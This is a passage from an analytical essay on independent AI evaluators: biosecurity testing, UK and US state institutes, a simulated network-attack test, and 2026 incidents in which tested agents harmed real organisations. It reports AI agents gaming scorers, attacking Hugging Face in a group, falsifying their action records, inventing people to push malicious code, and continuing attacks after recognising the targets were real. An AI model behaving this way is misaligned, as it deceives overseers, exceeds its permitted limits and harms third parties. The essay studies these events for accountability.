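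5. Someone who wants to cause mass harm makes the attempt, and nobody stops them.
6. The virus spreads widely before vaccines, treatments and public-health measures contain it.

The VCT measures only the first step. Even if the other steps are possible, a model that gives better advice adds to the risk only where a lack of advice holds people back. If most would-be attackers fail because they cannot get materials or lack hands-on skill, a model with a perfect score would add little to the risk.

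SecureBio tests part of the second step separately with BioTIER, which checks whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and still answer harmless ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that almost every model answered almost every harmless question, and that the lowest score was 75%. The safest models refused more of these questions, mostly ones close to dangerous subjects. But a model that refuses a plain request may still answer someone who tries to get round the refusal. When SecureBio assessed a group of OpenAI models before release, it did not systematically test such attempts and said it was uncertain whether the safeguards would withstand a highly motivated user. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained "a critical biosecurity consideration".

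In September 2026 Anthropic reported finding about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning biological activity in 30 days of use, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Anthropic could not tell whether anyone intended harm, and the people in its case studies were working scientists who may all have been doing legitimate research. Still, the cases suggest that evaluators should worry about help to trained people as well as to beginners. Experts can manage the third and fourth steps much better than beginners can.

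### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Sceptics expect most novices to fail at the third and fourth steps, which Hong and colleagues tested directly. Most of the team work at Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and one of the two senior authors works at METR. The team recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus.

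Participants had to work out the methods themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. AI users did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the work overall, with a higher share of the AI group completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

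The participants' experience helps explain the gap between the models' test scores and the trial's results. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. AI users' confidence in the models fell during the trial, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. The models often gave wrong answers on a genetic sequence analysis task, and a novice would struggle to notice. An expert might have caught the same errors, which is one reason questions written by experts can overstate a model's value to a beginner.

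The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. AI companies would prefer a reassuring result. But the researchers registered their main measure before the work began and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, so they had little room to adjust the result afterwards.

### Why the result does not settle the matter for later models

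So few participants succeeded that the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The ratio between the two groups' completion rates had a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either greatly reducing or greatly increasing completion. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence that these models did not make novices several times more successful, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

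The models have also changed. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the later weeks. Better accuracy on genetic sequences would remove one of the main obstacles they met, and Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology systems that already make fewer such errors. Users may also get better at using AI. Participants had four hours of training in it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. However, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and a model with more knowledge of virology does not improve its user's manual skills.

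The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything or combine the tasks into one continuous project. But they worked alone, could not study between sessions and had to stop after eight weeks, whereas a determined group could take longer and share the work.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They think relying on hands-on skill as a barrier gives a false sense of security. The trial is evidence against the strong form of this claim for the novices and models it studied, since nearly everyone in both groups failed. It does not refute their broader warning, because a barrier that stops 95% of students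 in one summer might not stop a few persistent people.

### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic already assumes that several of its models could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. Its case for low risk therefore depends on safeguards, and the trial's result would change that case only if Anthropic dropped the assumption. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic discussed the evidence on universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many questions. A separate chapter covered the production of novel weapons, where the concern is that a model could replace extremely specialised experts.

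Reuters reported that SecureBio published a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report, apparently the one from February, before turning to the next, from August. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent critique, cites SecureBio's work as an example of how an outside assessor could draw its own public conclusions about risk with all the non-public data behind a company's finding and answers to follow-up questions. Such a review can show that the evidence does not support a company's conclusion, but it is much less likely to reveal a danger that the company's experiments were not designed to find.

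In mid-October, SecureBio was still reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report. It had the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, at which evaluators need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. This gives SecureBio a reason to please the company it is reviewing, even though no money depends on the outcome.

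SecureBio has plenty to question in the August chapter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* presents the chapter as more serious than the misalignment rating that most coverage led with, because the filters had been off for eleven months. If low risk depends on safeguards, a reviewer needs to know who could use the models without them and whether anyone was checking those users' requests.

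Reviews of periodic risk reports can also miss models released between reports. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic let outsiders examine a similar version for other dangers, such as autonomy, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. The independent critique supported Anthropic's judgement that the model probably could not replace the experts needed for a novel weapon. But it found that this judgement may have relied on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. According to the critique, one automated test may also have used too small a computing budget to show what the model could do.

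## State evaluators: the UK AI Security Institute and the US centre CAISI

The UK and US governments fund their own evaluators, which therefore do not need money from donors or clients as private evaluators do. But both institutes still depend on companies for access. They test unreleased models by agreement, and neither has the legal power to demand access. The main exception among state bodies is the European AI Office, which enforces a law on the most capable models. Public funding also makes the two institutes dependent on their governments, which can change the institutes' missions and have done so in both countries.

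### Why the UK began testing models itself

The UK institute grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which Apollo advised in October 2023. The taskforce spent four months building what ministers called the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate frontier models. It became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

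Ministers set out their reasons for creating the institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Companies carried out most evaluations of the most advanced systems internally, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also required sensitive national-security knowledge that only a government could give its testers. Competition law limited what rival companies could tell one another, so the department hoped the institute could pass information between them.

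The institute's first mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would evaluate models, do its own safety research and share what it learned. Its early priorities were misuse, harms to society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The institute also had an economic purpose from the start, because the department expected safer AI to lead to wider use of AI in Britain.

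The department intended the institute to inform decisions and leave others to make them. The institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and took no responsibility for companies' release decisions. This caution had a good scientific basis. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the science was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. But these limits also mean that a company can release a model after receiving a worrying result.

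In 2024, the institute began testing models before their release. It planned three levels of testing. The first, automated tests with checks and reporting, would take one to two weeks. If the results were concerning, staff would move to the second level and spend another week or two looking for better ways to draw out the model's abilities. The deepest level, with outside experts and perhaps a study of human users, would take several weeks. Evaluators often get no more than two weeks' notice of a release, so a company can prevent the deepest tests without refusing a request for them.

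### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

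Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That claim is hard to reconcile with the founding document, which listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things the institute would test for. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent that a whole range of harms might now go unaddressed (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

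The institute's work on catastrophic risk changed much less. Weapons and cyberattacks had been priorities all along. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle also cited a warning, missing from the press release, that danger might come "from the models themselves". The institute's researchers published their criticism of scheming research five months after the renaming, so they were evidently still studying loss of control.

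The government announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day it renamed the institute. It wanted to use Anthropic's AI in public services and to sign similar agreements with other leading AI companies to support economic growth. UK AISI has written that outside evaluators gain legitimacy from having no conflicts of interest. The institute sells nothing to AI companies, but it is part of a government that wants to buy their products and attract their investment.

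A new prime minister broke up the science and technology department in July 2026 and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* also gives the Cabinet Office the lead on AI adoption across the civil service. The move may help the institute get a warning to the prime minister quickly. It also puts the people who test AI systems in the same department as those responsible for getting them adopted. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it develops safeguards as well as testing for dangers.

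### The American centre in 2026

The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden as part of NIST, the Department of Commerce's standards agency. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called CAISI "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

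CAISI's work has changed less than its name. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI but keep evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. Similarly, in May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the name of the consortium of some 280 organisations that advises it on measuring AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the consortium's new working groups still cover risks, bias, and chemical and biological security. But NIST has published so little about the consortium's meetings or results that outsiders cannot tell what the consortium achieved under either name.

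In the same month, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Until then, the Trump administration had mostly argued for leaving the industry alone.

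The centre lacked the leadership and money for this wider role. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI gets. METR's donors committed seven times the centre's annual funding in six months of 2026.

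In the autumn CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) traces the order's effects on NASA's documents and computer systems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems.

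The Associated Press described two more serious changes on 8 November, in an investigation ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political staff might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

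Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. The centre has also not stopped publishing entirely, since NIST lists guidance from it, under its new name, on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation. But general guidance cannot replace results for named models. If the centre published such results, readers could compare them with the company's own account and the UK's results, and would have some chance of noticing political interference.

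In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish CAISI in statute and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish or redirect the centre, but it would not by itself require companies to hand over their models.

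### A simulated attack in 32 steps

UK AISI has continued to publish results for named models. Its best-known test of 2026 was of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and released only to selected companies because of its skill at finding software flaws. AISI's write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, begins with short exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level exercises, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

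Each of these exercises tests one skill, but a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

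Mythos could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial ones. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos, which the institute tested in May, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

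The doubling from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of progress because each version made only ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for a success rate of 30%, and about 26% to 88% for a rate of 60%, so the two versions could be equally good at this test. The Cooling Tower result makes real improvement more likely, since the newer version solved a simulation that the earlier one had failed to solve. The average number of steps is also a better measure than the number of complete attacks, because it includes progress made in failed attempts.

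UK AISI concluded from the April test that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no staff defending it and lacked protective software that real networks often have. Mythos was also not penalised for setting off alarms, whereas on a real network an intruder that triggered an alert at the tenth step might be stopped before the thirty-second. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. Because the testers had told the model to attack, the test also did not show whether it would do so unprompted.

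The test may have understated the danger, because Mythos was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and an attacker with more money might get further. Many real organisations are also weakly defended. I don't think the result is evidence of an imminent catastrophe, though, since taking over a small company's network is a long way from disabling a power grid or a hospital system.

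The test has also quickly become dated. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, and the institute did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump. It expects undefended networks to become too easy to tell the best models apart, and plans to build simulations with active monitoring and defenders who respond.

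### Public money and private evaluators

State and private evaluators depend on each other for much of their work. The UK institute funds METR and has contracted Apollo to develop deception tests, and CAISI has had a research contract with SecureBio. By early 2024 the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had 22 partner organisations for its evaluations. It also gives away Inspect, the software it wrote to run its tests, so small evaluators don't have to build their own. NIST also lists a test that the UK and US bodies ran together on a model before its release, when both still had "safety" in their names.

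CAISI's partnership with Scale AI shows how a government and a company can divide such work. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale and CAISI developed 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale then ran about 30 models on them. The best were right about 67% of the time, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they identified a potential for misuse. Some of those answers would be reasonable, because working chemists ask the same questions. Scale wants to build similar tests in other fields and leave the policy decisions to the government. But it builds testing systems for both companies and governments, so it has commercial reasons to keep both happy.

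People move between these institutions as well. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined the UK institute as a research director in 2024, and in 2025 he led its researchers' criticism of scheming studies. The institute had contracted Apollo to work in this field, but the contract had evidently not made the institute reluctant to criticise work like Apollo's.

State funding makes a private evaluator less dependent on fees from AI companies but more dependent on the government. A government has no AI model to sell, but it has policies to defend and wants its economy to grow. It can also drop a subject suddenly, as the UK did with bias, and an evaluator that had hired staff for that subject would have to find other money or let them go. UK AISI also evaluates models itself and needs the companies' goodwill to get access to them, so it may prefer to fund contractors who do not upset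 those companies.

State money probably does more good than harm to an evaluator that has several other sources of income and can publish without a minister's approval. METR is closer to this position than most evaluators, since donations provide most of its income. An evaluator that relied on a single government contract would depend on the state instead of on an AI company.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This is too strong, since UK AISI chooses and publishes its own tests, but companies do still decide which outside evaluators get access. A clearinghouse could stop a company from choosing and paying its own examiner. A publicly funded one would also need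 legal protection from ministers, or it would be as politically exposed as CAISI has been.

### What their findings have changed

The clearest claim of influence still comes from Brundage and colleagues, who wrote that developers fixed problems the two institutes had found. UK AISI was vaguer about how its work might influence developers. It wrote that they could improve their safeguards after learning about specific attacks, but did not name a model or safeguard that had changed.

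Anthropic had already restricted Mythos when it announced the model, and UK AISI published its results afterwards, so the case is not a clear example of a state evaluator changing a release. Anthropic also seems to have influenced the American agreements of May 2026 more than either institute did. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's announcement was a decisive factor in the administration's change of attitude, and notes that David Sacks had left as the president's AI adviser in March.

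UK AISI could offer confirmation where Anthropic could not, because the institute had no interest in making the model sound impressive. A company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also advertising it, so a sceptical official would have had good reason to discount the claim. The institute used its results to urge organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs, but it is much harder to establish whether any of them did so because of the test.

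CAISI has decided to stop publishing its findings, which makes it almost impossible for outsiders to tell whether they have any effect. Companies may be fixing dangerous models because of them, or officials may be ignoring them.

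## The incidents of 2026: evaluators as cause and as investigators

Cybersecurity tests like UK AISI's simulated company network should keep the attack inside the simulation, but in several tests in 2026, AI agents also attacked real organisations. An outside evaluator had set up some of those tests, and UK AISI ran one. Evaluators also investigated what had gone wrong, beginning with the break-in at Hugging Face.

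### Irregular and its clients' models

Irregular, a company based in Tel Aviv, sets up realistic hacking exercises for AI models. It describes itself as the "first frontier security lab", according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, it was formerly called Pattern Labs and raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. Anthropic credits such partners with independent assessments of its models, but also calls them vendors. "Vendor" seems more accurate, since Irregular supplies a test and the AI company decides what to do about the result.

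After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs for signs of unwanted internet access. It found three incidents, all involving Irregular's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each exercise, a Claude model had to break into a fictional organisation's network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, and they got into the systems of three real organisations.

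In the most serious incident, which spanned four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this did not make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

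In Apollo's work with OpenAI, models behaved better when they suspected a test, but here that suspicion made a model more dangerous. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then mistakenly concluded that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic thought the three cases were consistent with newer models responding more appropriately, but acknowledged that they were not a controlled comparison.

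Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company had noticed the open connection, and Anthropic said both could have caught it by checking the network beforehand or reading the run records more thoroughly. It promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which seems right because it had told its models they were offline without making sure. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused in January. Anthropic did not discover it until August, and its search covered about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The same outside partner had built all four tests, as noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out.

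Meta and OpenAI also reported incidents in Irregular's tests. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breached an outside company's systems, and Meta said the testing firm had mistakenly given the model internet access through a configuration error, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. OpenAI disclosed its case on 4 August. The Hugging Face break-in was a separate case because it began in OpenAI's own testing environment. The Record treats it as separate, but some coverage, including eSecurity Planet's, groups it with the incidents in Irregular's tests.

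Irregular replied that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that there were no "current open issues", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). (A sandbox is a sealed environment for running software.) Irregular also called for closer cooperation across the industry. It is right that no model had to break out, but this does little for its defence, because the open connection was a fault in the test it supplied. The three AI companies, which compete with one another, had all relied on Irregular to keep dangerous tests contained.

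### The UK institute's own incident

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the models internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

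In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm but said the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had never seen a clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without instructions to do so.

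Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort.

UK AISI accepted much of the blame. It had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents what they must not do online, and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. In some runs, faulty instructions had made it appear that the agent could finish the exercise only by going beyond the intended limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so UK AISI's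 mistakes explain only part of what happened.

According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators asked whether the year's incidents were stunts to show off powerful products. This is implausible for UK AISI, which has no model to sell and had to admit mistakes in its work. It is also implausible for the Hugging Face attack, since Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

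### Six days inside OpenAI

In late July METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally using independent researchers (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August.

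The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. A single two-day visit was planned, but OpenAI invited them back to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data that they had noted in their drafts. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free AI from OpenAI to analyse the material.

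OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to pass their tests, but many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the benchmark, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not using a scorer that checked for cheating, so the agents could have got full marks by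 submitting the answers they already had.

Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though every case the investigators found was a small test. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

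These findings fit METR's earlier conclusion that agents misbehave to finish tasks rather than to gain long-term power. They also show that agents with this motive can do a lot of harm. Hundreds of agents pursued a joint project for days before anyone at OpenAI understood what they were doing, though they were not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense because OpenAI had launched them itself.

### What the inquiry could not examine

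OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added one about whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and how well the company had responded. The investigators also could not run the research model mainly responsible for the behaviour. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too.

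The three investigators had far too much text to read in six days, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One failed to make clear that an agent's action had been plainly malicious. METR noticed no lies in the analysis, but was not confident that it would have detected them. Running another company's model on a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check.

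OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. The investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admitted that this had affected their judgement while drafting and editing, but stood by their conclusions.

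Readers commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong were less satisfied. One thought the team far too small and its remit far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and did not have to invite the investigators back. That goes too far, since the investigators published a detailed and embarrassing account, and OpenAI gave them more data when they asked. The criticism of the remit is harder to answer, because an inquiry into how the agents behaved could be completely honest without examining whether OpenAI had been careless.

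### How OpenAI's account compares

OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

OpenAI covered a longer period in its account and admitted that it had missed several warnings. Agents had begun leaving messages for one another during training in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. It made some fixes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, one day before the events that led to the attack. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some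 of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. These admissions are directly relevant to whether the company had been careless, which the outside investigators were not allowed to assess.

The two accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI described the agents as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. METR found that learning how to trick the scorer had mattered more, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Hiding the answers better could help prevent a repeat if agents mainly want answers, but agents that want to fool whatever is checking them may attack any automated check. OpenAI's own evidence partly supports METR's reading, because it includes attempts to mislead the grader. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

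OpenAI had better evidence than METR about causes. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, there were 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that during one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for forbidden shortcuts. More reassuringly, it found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. An outside investigator should test this kind of claim, but METR's agreement did not cover it.

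### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. Anthropic announced in September that METR would independently investigate the incidents in its tests. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, whom Anthropic will allow to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two can agree to extend it. In July Anthropic had also discussed letting METR run the models involved.

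These terms correct some of the weaknesses of the OpenAI inquiry. METR can look for a wider pattern of misbehaviour, and it has weeks instead of six days. But an agreement with Anthropic cannot oblige Irregular to open its records, which METR might need to establish how the misunderstanding arose. Anthropic had also carried out its own first review with the help of Irregular, the evaluator whose system was at fault.

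UK AISI also intends to have METR review its incident. UK AISI is one of METR's funders, so METR has a financial conflict in this review that it does not have with the AI companies. A second reviewer that receives no money from UK AISI would make the result easier to trust.

### Duties to people outside the test

A badly run evaluation used to produce little worse than a wrong result, but it can now harm people who have no part in the test and do not know it is happening.

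When testers switch off a model's safeguards, the test environment has to provide the protection. Anthropic wants test environments, including those that vendors build, to meet the same security standard as any other system its models run in. UK AISI will now allow internet access only when someone can justify it, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It will also check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. This check may help as much as stronger barriers, since unsolvable tasks contributed to both the Hugging Face attack and UK AISI's incident. However, a model tested without internet access may look less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands. UK AISI hopes that finer controls on what agents can reach online will keep its tests realistic enough.

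Who should pay for any damage is less clear. The Record asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether the affected organisations were considering legal action and whether law enforcement had contacted the companies, but none responded. A developer can argue that the evaluator left the connection open, and the evaluator can reply that the developer's model did the attacking and that the developer should have checked the connection too. A victim should not have to settle that argument before getting compensation. It would be fairer for the developer to pay first and then recover a share from the evaluator under their contract, because the developer chose the evaluator and usually has more money. Unlimited liability would drive out small evaluators, but evaluators with no liability would have too little reason to check their work.

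Victims also need to know that an incident has happened. Anthropic contacted the three organisations three days after it had identified the first incidents, but some of those incidents dated back to April. The two it could reach had noticed nothing and found out only because Anthropic had searched its own records. Evaluators should search theirs in the same way. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. Contracts should also let evaluators warn victims without first asking the client's permission, since evaluators' confidentiality terms were not written with victims in mind.

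### Attacks on METR

METR's announcement was mainly about outsiders who had attacked METR. In March 2026 someone stole a credential that METR used to run publicly available models, after one of its researchers had accidentally left an application open to the internet. Over three weeks the thief used about $600,000 worth of AI, more than METR and Redwood needed for the whole Hugging Face inquiry. METR was slow to notice, partly because it was used to heavy use and partly because the developer had provided the credits for free, so spending had no natural limit.

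In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff, apparently seeking money and perhaps access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database that included some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR found no sign that the attackers had obtained any non-public data. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal ones, and begun monitoring for unusual use of its credentials. Before publishing its account of the attacks, METR showed it to several AI companies and made minor changes to the wording.

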